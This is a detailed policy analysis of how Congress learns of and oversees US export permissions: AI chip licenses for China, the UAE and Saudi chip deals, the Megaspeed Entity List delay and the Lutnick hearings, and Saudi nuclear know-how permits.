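This would not have mattered in early 2026, when the average approval was worth more than $1 billion, but it would matter if there were more buyers. If 500 Chinese universities each bought a server with eight H200s, they would buy 4,000 chips in total, as many as BYD did. Their orders would need 500 notices instead of the one needed for BYD's, more than twice the high estimate for a whole year. The license requirement also applies when a chip changes hands inside China, so resales of used servers could add many more notices.

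A dollar threshold like the one for arms sales would remove these cases, but exporters could avoid it by splitting a sale across several applications. At $27,000 a chip, the $50 million threshold for general defense articles equals about 1,850 H200s. BYD's 4,000 chips cost roughly $108 million and would need a notice. If Nvidia split that sale into three applications of $36 million each, none would reach the threshold.

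A better threshold would count everything that one end user and its affiliates buy over a year, so that an exporter couldn't avoid it by splitting an order among several trading firms. It should also be set in computing power rather than dollars. Inflation has made the arms thresholds stricter over time, but the price of a given amount of compute tends to fall, so a dollar threshold for chips would exempt larger and larger sales from notice.

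BIS's remote-access rule already contains a suitable threshold, equal to about 760 H200s. Applying it to each end user's total purchases over a year would exempt the 500 universities but still cover BYD, even if BYD split its order.

### The objections

Presidents have lived with a 30-day notice for arms sales for decades, even though those sales are also part of diplomacy. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) makes this comparison in support of the bill. BIS's licensing power also came from Congress, and a joint resolution that the president can veto satisfies *Chadha*. A president might still reasonably object that trade in chips is part of diplomacy with China, and that no foreign government will bargain seriously over a license that Congress can delay. This objection is stronger against the rest of the act. A ban on Blackwell sales with no waiver would take away a choice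 that Trump has now. Banks presents the ban as a way to reinforce Trump's own policy, but Trump would lose the power to change that policy, even if he agrees with it.

The delay is modest for sales on this scale. Nvidia said its H200 approvals followed more than half a year of review, so another 30 days would have lengthened the wait by about a sixth. The temporary ban could last much longer, because nobody knows when Commerce would finish the strategy.

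Opponents also warn of lost sales. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should protect American technology without harming the chip industry. The act would cancel licenses worth up to $24 billion at the H200's price. But a buyer who wants 10,000 H200s is unlikely to go elsewhere because of a 30-day wait. The losses would come from the ban and the canceled licenses, and Congress could have required the notice without either. Beijing and Nvidia had also stopped most of these sales before Congress acted. The act would make some other exports easier, since approved American companies could send chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license.

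Companies have more reason to worry about leaks. Every few days, a notice would show dozens of members and their staff a rival's largest order and its conditions. The committees can already request the same files, and the same limits on publication would apply to the notices. But no clause can stop someone from anonymously calling a reporter, and a leak would do more damage while the sale was still pending. The June amendment sensibly limits what a resolution may disclose, which is the part of the problem a statute can control.

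The "veto power" that Tom's Hardware said H.R. 6875 would give Congress would in practice be as weak as its power over arms sales, which it has never used successfully. Apparently for this reason, S. 4456 leaves out the resolution and relies on the certifications, which may be the more realistic design. An official who must sign a statement that Tencent has no military ties takes a personal risk, and the signed statement gives a committee something specific to ask about at a hearing, though the committee would still have no quick way to act on the answer.

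The act also has no equivalent of tiered review, the informal stage at which committee leaders can place a hold on an arms sale. The committees would first see a chip sale after BIS had finished its review and settled the conditions. By then, changing the terms would mean reopening an agreement among four departments.

Congress could fix this without a statute, since tiered review is not based on one either. A committee leader could use the existing right to license files to ask BIS for every covered application as it arrives. That would give the committees an extra two months with an average case. BIS would have to hand over the files, but unlike the State Department, it has no custom of waiting to proceed until a committee leader is satisfied.

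## Chips for the Gulf states and other permissions outside the license file

A committee that asked BIS for every chip license application as it arrived would still miss some of the government's largest decisions about compute. Officials can also decide who gets chips through an agreement with another country, a private letter to one company, or a list of buyers that don't need a license. The main example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 its leading AI company needed a license for every advanced American chip, and by July 2026 it needed none.

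### What the governments announced

The United States and the UAE agreed on an AI partnership during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Abu Dhabi would get a one-gigawatt AI data center, part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, and the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department's four-paragraph announcement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, does not include a number of chips.

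The usual figure for the UAE is 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, which came from unnamed sources in Reuters stories like KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) put the number under discussion at more than a million. Congress was no better informed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that the US and the UAE had announced the purchase of 500,000 chips, probably relying on the same press reports. In June 2026, Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* added, also from Reuters, that a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

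Companies gave the first figures on chips for Saudi Arabia. Nvidia said in May 2025 that it would ship 18,000 chips to Humain, a startup backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The US and Saudi governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI that November, and the public learned its contents from official summaries. Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) relied on a White House fact sheet. According to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), the State Department listed "the supply of advanced semiconductors" among the memorandum's subjects.

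The Commerce Department published the first official chip numbers a day after the Saudi memorandum. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, it said that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, part of the Blackwell line that BIS does not allow China to buy. For G42, that was about a third of its reported annual share. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not publish. It announced the approvals before settling all the terms, while BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies.

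BIS would not have to include either approval in its yearly report on blacklisted companies, because neither country is under a US arms embargo. The AI OVERWATCH Act also would not require notice of the approvals, since it covers only buyers from China and a few other adversaries.

### No license at all

BIS went further in July 2026 with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology and into Country Group A:5, which is for close partners. UAE government agencies, G42, the related company Core42, and eight American technology companies can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. Other buyers there still need one.

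BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's support in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States, and its own export control system, which a BIS officer posted there helps to monitor. The law firm Skadden expected "potentially significant quantities" of additional exports without a license (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026).

BIS processes about 30,500 license applications a year and estimated that the rule would reduce that number by about 50. A legislator comparing two annual reports would not notice a drop of less than 0.2 percent, even though a single application of this kind could cover 35,000 Blackwell chips.

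BIS also announced that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. MGX will still need licenses, and a committee could request the files. But the files would show officials carrying out a policy that BIS had published before it received the applications.

### What members of Congress asked for

Democrats objected to both Gulf deals from the start. In May 2025 a group of Senate Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, urging them to reconsider. That December, according to Middle East Eye, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate the UAE sales. In February 2026 Warren asked the Senate to vote on a resolution calling for the sales to be reversed (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*,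 2026). House Oversight Democrats asked Commerce's acting inspector general whether BIS had assessed the effects of sending chips to the UAE, and whether it had shared any assessment with the committees.

The requests became more specific after the July rule. In an August 5 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked for copies of any analysis of the risk that China could use G42's chips. Citing Politico, she wrote that the administration had overruled career staff who advised against the change. She also noted that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the four international export control groups.

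Two weeks later Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, sent Lutnick a letter with six questions (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked whether the State, Defense and Energy departments had agreed to the change. They also requested any recommendations against it and the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls. They asked for answers by September 2.

Both letters discuss World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of it days before Trump's inauguration. The timing gives Congress a good reason to ask how officials made the decision, but the letters contain no direct evidence that the purchase influenced it.

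The members received very little information, at least publicly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty Financial or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer the same question about Lutnick. By early December neither member had announced a reply to the August letter, though Commerce may have answered privately. The minority staff of the Senate committee that oversees BIS compiled its June chronology mostly from newspaper stories and public statements.

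### The law on international agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of international agreements that the president does not submit to the Senate as treaties. In 2022 Congress extended the act to some non-binding texts. Every month the Secretary must send the previous month's texts to the party leaders in both chambers, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The State Department must also publish most of them, usually within 120 days after they take effect.

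A non-binding text falls under the act if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either committee has written to the Secretary of State about it.

The act very probably applies to the Gulf deals. If they are binding, it covers them without further conditions. If they aren't, they still look significant under the State Department's criteria, which include a text's importance to relations with the other country and congressional or public interest. BIS cited the UAE framework as a reason for changing its regulations, which makes it hard for the administration to argue that the framework is minor.

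The administration has a few possible defenses under the act. The act exempts non-binding texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, but the chip commitments seem to rest on Commerce's licensing powers. The administration could also argue that the UAE deal was never final, and Reuters reported in June 2025 that the data center project was far from settled. But in a July 2026 press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the framework as "signed in May 2025". The strongest defense would be that no full written text exists, because the act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no explicit rule for non-binding oral understandings.

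Meeks's request suggests that the State Department had not sent the UAE text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee should have received it in mid-2025, and its ranking member was still asking for it in August 2026. Meeks's letter went to Lutnick, however, and the duty belongs to Rubio. Meeks is one of the four people whose letter to the Secretary of State brings a non-binding text under the act, so sending the same request to Rubio would have removed any argument over whether the deal was significant. (The Senate Democrats' letter of May 2025 did go to Rubio, and a signature from one of the four would arguably have been enough.)

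This route has worked before. In April 2025 the ranking member of Senate Foreign Relations used it to request the government's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report the next month.

The text of the UAE deal might not include chip numbers, because the two governments could have left those to later licenses. The act also gives Congress no power to stop a deal. But members could at least learn from the text whether the United States had promised the UAE a number of chips, and what it had received in return.

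### A private letter and a share of the revenue

The letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025 changed no published rule, so BIS did not have to tell Congress about it. The letter was not a license application either, so it would not count in any licensing total.

Four months later, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips to China for a fee, according to Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025). Each company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales in return for export licenses. Six Democratic senators wrote in a letter that the arrangement "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws", according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. They included the senior Democrats on the Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Banking and Intelligence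 committees, who were among the members best placed to know about such a deal in advance but were asking about it only after it was made.

The senators had a reasonable legal case. ECRA forbids BIS from charging a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government could answer that the companies had volunteered to pay, but nobody outside the government and the companies could judge that without seeing the terms. The later 25 percent charge on H200s is easier to examine because it is a tariff with published rules.

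The private letter that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 was broader. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) quotes it as requiring a license for exports "to all destinations worldwide" and says that BIS relied partly on its power over "emerging and foundational technologies". The public learned of both letters from the companies, and a company with less visible products could have kept such a letter secret.

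### Trusted buyers

The UAE list has the same effect on oversight as the site approvals that BIS used to give foreign-owned chip factories in China, because BIS does not review each sale under either arrangement. In September 2025 BIS announced that it would end the site approvals, which its fiscal 2025 report called a "loophole". Ten months later it created the UAE list. The two decisions are compatible, because the UAE is a military partner and China is an adversary.

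The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) sets out how a company gets onto the UAE list. The company asks the bureau for an opinion, and the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days. Congress has no role. The Defense and Energy Departments have no stated role either, though both review ordinary license applications.

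BIS publishes a list of the companies it approves, so Congress learns more about the buyers than it would from a confidential license, but much less about the sales. Unlike a license, the list sets no limit on how many chips a buyer may receive. The entries for G42 and Core42 give no address, so a reader can't tell which data centers will get the chips. Exporters must keep records and declare valuable shipments to the government, but these records cover only chips that have already left the country.

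The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. Congress can use that date as a deadline for asking what they have received. No comparable date applies to the American companies on the list.

### Data centers that report instead of applying

Before November 2026, exporters could send advanced chips to most countries without a license, even though the regulations still required one. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would enforce the worldwide requirement only for certain destinations and for companies from countries under an arms embargo. Exporters to Malaysia, for example, did not need to apply, so BIS has no license files for those sales.

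The November rule on remote access restored the license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American-owned companies that the rule exempts must meet reporting requirements instead. An American cloud company could therefore build a very large data center in Malaysia without appearing in any count of licenses, but BIS would still receive information about it.

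Another exemption leaves a weaker record. Data centers that rent compute to Chinese companies do not need the new license if the customer uses the compute for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. The same chips can train AI models, and the data center's operator is in the best position to know how the customer uses them. An operator that decides the exemption applies has no reason to file an application.

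### What a committee could get by asking

ECRA gives congressional committees a right to information that BIS obtains under the export rules, which clearly includes reports from American data centers and the applications for the G42 and Humain licenses. The right less clearly covers documents that BIS wrote itself, such as the H20 letter or an analysis of the UAE, and officials could claim that the analysis is privileged.

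| Permission | Who holds the record | Duty to tell Congress | Reach of a committee request |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi agreements | Commerce, State | Very probably, under the Case-Zablocki Act | Best made to the Secretary of State |
| 2025 licenses for G42 and Humain | BIS | None | Full, including the conditions |
| License-free chips for listed UAE buyers | Exporters, government export filings | The rule, but no sales | Whatever BIS has collected |
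| Private letters to companies | BIS, the company | None | Probable |
| H20 revenue share | Commerce, the companies | None | Clear only if it is a license condition |
| American-owned data centers in the five countries | BIS | The rule, but no reports | Full |

In the Senate, the Banking Committee oversees BIS and can request license files, while Foreign Relations receives the texts of international agreements. Warren can therefore demand the conditions on G42's license, but the Case-Zablocki Act does not entitle her to the agreement that preceded it. House Foreign Affairs and its ranking member, Meeks, have both powers, but Meeks invoked neither in the August letter.

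## Megaspeed: an inquiry into a decision not taken

A committee can request an agreement with a foreign government or a private letter to Nvidia, but when officials decide not to restrict a company, there may be no document to request. Congress ran into this problem with Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that US officials suspect of helping Nvidia chips reach China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Congress took up the delay only after the press reported it.

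### What the government did in 2025

*JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), published on November 17, gives the two departments' account. Commerce had noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip smuggling. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

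The statement praises Commerce's "excellent work" under Secretary Howard Lutnick but never mentions the Entity List. It calls the June inspection an "enforcement action", although an inspection does not stop anyone from selling to a company. Listing Megaspeed largely stops sales to it, because BIS now refuses any license for the company by default.

It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, within two years, Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary sent China Nvidia chips worth $7.5 billion or more. The BIS rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. If Nvidia kept to its no-sell list, it had stopped supplying Megaspeed 17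 months before BIS added the company to the Entity List. But the no-sell list binds only Nvidia, and Megaspeed could still have tried to buy from server makers and resellers.

### The reports of November 2026

In October 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

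On November 10 the New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department was delaying the listing although several agencies wanted it. A day later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, cited unnamed officials who said Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" colleagues' efforts against Megaspeed for fear of escalating the trade war with China. The officials also said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House meeting on November 5 why Megaspeed wasn't on the list, and Lutnick replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it."

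The Times also reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Kessler had authorized the contact. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized it beforehand and had told the investigators to continue "strictly by the book". Nvidia has said it routinely talks to BIS to provide information and seek guidance.

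### Who "has the pen"

On November 13 Bessent confirmed the disagreement on CNBC. He said the Treasury, the Defense and State Departments and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen".

Commerce formally has only one vote on the End-User Review Committee, which adds companies to the list by majority vote, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2025). Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins "where appropriate". If the Treasury took part in this case, a majority of three of the five members wanted Megaspeed listed. If it did not, State and Defense had two of the four votes, and Energy's view is not public. The Trade Representative has no vote.

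But members vote only after the chair circulates a proposal, which is probably what Bessent meant by "the pen". It isn't clear whether any department made a formal proposal, or whether the arguments stayed in meetings between senior officials. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard other agencies on such a matter.

Commerce may have delayed because it was protecting Nvidia, or because it had largely stopped listing companies while the United States negotiated with China. The long pause in additions to the list, which also kept DeepSeek off it, suggests a general policy, which a president could legitimately choose even if Congress disliked it. But such a policy would not explain why Kessler stopped an investigation in 2025, if the Times is right that he did. A committee would need the internal messages to tell the two explanations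 apart.

### From a promise to a subpoena vote

Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the House Democrats who had asked about the UAE in August, sent Lutnick another letter on November 19. They asked whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the investigation, whether BIS had halted its own inquiry, and whether Lutnick had talked to Nvidia about Megaspeed. The Senate Banking Committee sought similar answers in person.

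Lutnick changed his commitments on testifying several times. CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* reported the first commitment. Bragg (2026), in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*, and Prokerala's *US Commerce Secretary agrees to Dec 17 Senate Banking appearance* (2026) cover the reversals.

| Date in 2026 | Lutnick | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
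| November 13 | Agrees to testify on December 10 | |
| December 1 | Withdraws, then agrees to appear later | Two House committees question Jensen Huang in private |
| December 2 | Agrees to a private interview under oath on December 17, then hours later to a public hearing | The same committees question Teter in private |
| December 3 | Senate Banking authorizes a subpoena in case Lutnick fails to appear | Jensen Huang testifies in public to Senate Banking |
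| December 7 | | The House releases the transcript of Teter's testimony |
| December 10 | | Date on which Senate Banking has asked Kessler to testify |
| December 17 | Public hearing | |

The White House had at first told Lutnick not to appear, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick Reverses and Will Testify Before Congress* (2026). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called Lutnick's withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and demanded that Commerce keep its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. Lutnick wrote "I have nothing to hide" when he agreed to the public hearing.

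Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, still pushed for a subpoena the next day. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that the committee approved the motion by voice vote without audible opposition. The motion lets Scott issue the subpoena without returning to the committee if Lutnick skips the hearing. Commerce's announcement says that Lutnick will appear "voluntarily" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

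As of December 8, Lutnick had not testified. A White House official said Trump "maintains complete confidence" in him. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce.

### Interviews and hearings

Most officials testify voluntarily, after negotiating the date and the subjects. That is quicker than a subpoena, but the witness can withdraw, as Lutnick did on December 1.

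The transcribed interview that Lutnick first accepted might have produced more facts than the public hearing that replaced it. Lawyers and members can question a witness for hours in such an interview and follow up on each answer, while each senator usually has only a few minutes in a public hearing. Scott called the change "a win for the American people", and voters will certainly see more of a hearing, but Commerce had promised to publish the interview transcript quickly.

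In a long private interview, Teter testified that he had contacted BIS after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang, because he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could help. He said he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. According to Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat on the Senate committee, Teter also said that he'd had direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them, and had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account is right, some Chinese buyers saw drafts of American chip rules before most members of Congress did.

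After the House released the transcript, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China, said there were "real questions" about Nvidia's compliance, including whether Jensen Huang had directed improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang. They did not present these as findings.

### What happens if a secretary refuses

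A subpoena is a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. If Lutnick ignored one, the Senate could vote to hold him in contempt of Congress, a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail. But the US attorney in Washington, who works for the Justice Department, would handle the prosecution. Since 1984 the department has maintained that it need not prosecute officials who withhold information under a presidential claim of executive privilege, the right to keep internal advice secret.

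In a close precedent, the House held Wilbur Ross, then Trump's Commerce Secretary, in contempt in 2019 over documents about the census, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers, went to prison for contempt in 2024, but both had left the government before they defied their subpoenas, and a different administration prosecuted them.

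The Senate can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but the statute that allows this does not cover executive officials who refuse on grounds the executive branch has authorized. The House has sued without such a statute, with slow results. Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, answered questions in June 2021, more than two years after the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed him. Either chamber could in theory arrest a witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

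The department that would decide whether to prosecute Lutnick had publicly praised his work three weeks earlier, but the threat of a subpoena still seems to have worked within two days. Scott credited "my subpoena threats". It probably mattered that he is a Republican whose committee could count on Republican votes, because a subpoena from the president's own party is politically damaging even if nobody enforces it.

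A subpoena could compel Lutnick to attend, but he could still claim privilege for conversations with Trump or decline to discuss an active criminal investigation. Asked about the November 5 meeting, Bessent told CNBC, "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room."

Congress has stronger leverage through money. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. He said he was prepared to withhold funding from the department. A broad cut could harm BIS, the office Congress wants to work better, which is already processing fewer applications than it used to. A limit on spending by the secretary's own office would avoid that problem.

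### The classified memo

Some of the most important evidence is classified. Curi and Caputo report that Lutnick received an intelligence memo in May 2026, shortly before a trip to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who is also the national security adviser, had overseen the memo. Curi and Caputo's sources said it described the problems with Megaspeed, and Lotz and Pantazi say it warned about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. If so, Lutnick had a written warning about six months before the listing.

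The Banking Committee's right to see export records probably does not cover the memo, which came from officials outside BIS. The executive also decides which committees receive a classified document, and the Intelligence Committee has a much stronger claim to intelligence reports than the Banking Committee does. Cotton's interest may therefore matter more than Scott's in this part of the inquiry.

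Even senators who have read the memo could not quote it at the public hearing on December 17. They could ask when Lutnick received it, whether he read it and what he did next, then continue in a closed session if he said the answers were classified.

### Why no reporting law covered it

BIS publishes every addition to the Entity List but not proposals that fail or never come to a vote. The other reporting rules, existing and proposed, would not have covered Megaspeed either.

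| Rule | Why it would not have disclosed the delay |
|---|---|
| Yearly report on blacklisted companies | Megaspeed was not on the list, and Singapore is not under a US arms embargo |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | It requires notice before BIS approves a license, not when BIS declines to restrict a buyer |
| Committee's right to export records | It covers Nvidia's sales records from May 2025, but only if a committee leader asks for them |

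Even now that BIS has listed Megaspeed and its affiliates, the yearly report would omit a license for any of them, because none of these companies is in an embargoed country. Before November 2026, exporters could generally send advanced chips to Singapore without a license, so there was probably no application on file to draw a committee's attention.

The committee's right to request information came closest to giving Congress a way to find out. From mid-2025, any chair or ranking member with jurisdiction could have requested Nvidia's sales records, but they would have needed to know that the investigation existed.

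A law could require a report on decisions not to act, but it would need to define them, because most unlisted companies have never been considered for listing. A workable definition would cover any company that a member of the End-User Review Committee has formally proposed and the committee has not listed within, say, 90 days. The reports would have to be confidential, although secrecy had less value in this case after June 2025, by which time agents had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive.

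Officials could avoid such a report by keeping their proposals informal, and Commerce could avoid it by not counting them. Congress could reduce the second problem by letting each department report its own stalled proposals directly to the committees. That would still require a cabinet secretary to inform on a colleague. Bessent did so on television, but only after newspapers had reported the story.

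## Nuclear technology permits for Saudi Arabia

Between December 2017 and February 2019, the Energy Department gave American companies seven permits to share nuclear know-how with Saudi Arabia. Most members of Congress seem to have learned of the permits from news reports in March 2019, seven years before the Megaspeed case, although Congress has stronger rights to information about nuclear exports than about chip exports.

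### Agreements for reactors, permits for know-how

An American company can't sell a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel abroad until the United States has a framework agreement with the buyer's country, called a "123 agreement" after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list the conditions, which include international inspections and a promise not to use American supplies for weapons. The president must send each agreement, with an assessment of the risk that it will help the country build nuclear weapons, to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees for 30 days of consultation. Congress then has 60 days to consider it.

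As with arms sales, Congress can block an agreement with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. But congressional leaders have a harder time avoiding a vote on an agreement than on an arms sale. Both chambers introduce a resolution automatically, and a committee that has not reported it within 45 days loses control of it. The House has no such procedure for arms sales.

The president may also exempt an agreement from some of the conditions, but it then takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. This gives Congress a veto compatible with *Chadha*, because Congress can stop the agreement by doing nothing. Presidents seem to avoid this route. No agreement in force relies on such an exemption, and India's exemption came from a separate law.

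Companies that want to share only knowledge, such as blueprints, manuals, training or advice, use a separate process under Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations. Before issuing a permit, the Secretary of Energy must find that the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the secretary must consult the Commerce and Defense departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other country does not need a 123 agreement, and Congress does not review the permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019).

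This arrangement makes sense for most permits, since companies have to share some technical information to compete for a contract. But when a country is looking to buy its first reactor, the permits are an early sign of where policy is going, and they are issued before there is an agreement for Congress to review.

### Seven permits in 14 months

In 2016 the Energy Department returned an American company's application because the Saudi government had not responded to a request for assurances about how it would use the technology. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia asked suppliers in the United States, South Korea, China, Russia and France for proposals for its first nuclear power plant. Approvals came quickly after that. *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, gives the dates when Energy Secretary Rick Perry signed them.

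| Date signed | Permits | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 13, 2017 | 1 | The State Department briefed two committees' staff on nuclear talks the same day |
| March 30, 2018 | 1 | The two governments held formal talks in London that month |
| June 21, 2018 | 2 | |
| August 29, 2018 | 1 | |
| October 18, 2018 | 1 | Saudi agents had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi 16 days earlier |
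| February 18, 2019 | 1 | Perry testified to the Senate 38 days later |

It is unclear whether the officials who briefed committee staff on December 13, 2017 mentioned the permit that Perry signed that day.

The department's regulations let it give a copy of a permit to anyone who asks at its public reading room. It keeps a permit private if the applicant shows that publication would cause "substantial harm to its competitive position". In this case, the department said it had withheld information because "the companies determined" that the permits contained proprietary business information. That wording suggests the department accepted the companies' judgment rather than requiring them to show the harm.

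The Daily Beast broke the story in late March 2019, reporting six permits, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 19*. Perry confirmed at a Senate hearing the next day that there had been approvals, and the department then gave the total as seven. Malaysiakini's *US energy secretary unsure if Saudi nuclear approvals came after Khashoggi killing* reported the department's statement that the permits did not allow companies to transfer "nuclear material, equipment or components". Saudi Arabia could not have made bomb fuel from these permits alone.

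Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, asked Perry at the hearing whether any of the approvals had come after the killing of Khashoggi, who lived in Virginia. Perry claimed not to know, although he had signed the latest one less than six weeks earlier. Kaine sent the question in writing and also asked Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who did not answer it either.

Kaine told the Senate on April 10 that the department had published such permits in the past, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of John P. Abizaid* (2019). He also argued that a company could protect its technology without hiding its name or the date of its permit. This answers the department well, especially on dates. A company's name can reveal that it is competing for a contract, but a date seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

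Kaine announced the dates on June 4, after more than two months of requests and a direct appeal from Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to Arms Control Today's *Saudi Nuclear Permissions Granted After Murder* (2019). Kaine said the approvals showed Trump's "eagerness to give the Saudis anything they want" (De Luce, Windrem and Hayes, *Trump admin gave green light to nuclear permits for Saudi Arabia*, 2019). Some members of Congress had probably known about the permits before the press did, since the Carnegie Endowment (2019) wrote that April that Congress and the administration had already been arguing over them for several months.

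The law favored Congress throughout. Section 303 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Energy Department to keep its oversight committees "fully and currently informed" of its activities, and requires every agency to give those committees any information on nuclear energy they request. Another section protects companies' trade secrets as far as the law allows, but that is a weak reason to withhold a date from a committee. However, section 303, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, sets no deadline. There is also no deadline for giving the committees the chip license files they are entitled to.

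### What the auditors found

Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Democrat Robert Menendez and the Republican Marco Rubio, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the administration's nuclear talks with Saudi Arabia. A 2008 law requires the president to keep the two foreign affairs committees "fully and currently informed" of any negotiations toward a 123 agreement.

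The auditors had trouble getting information too. The Energy Department gave them details of the permit applications, but neither it nor the State Department would provide a list of meetings with Saudi officials. The National Security Council declined an interview. GAO relied on documents and more than 30 interviews with former officials, congressional staff and others.

It identified two briefings for the committees, in December 2017 and January 2018. The committees apparently did not get another briefing until more than a year after the formal talks in March 2018. One former staff member had learned of those talks from a press article days before they took place. Another said that since late 2017 agencies had shared information only under pressure, such as when senators held up nominations.

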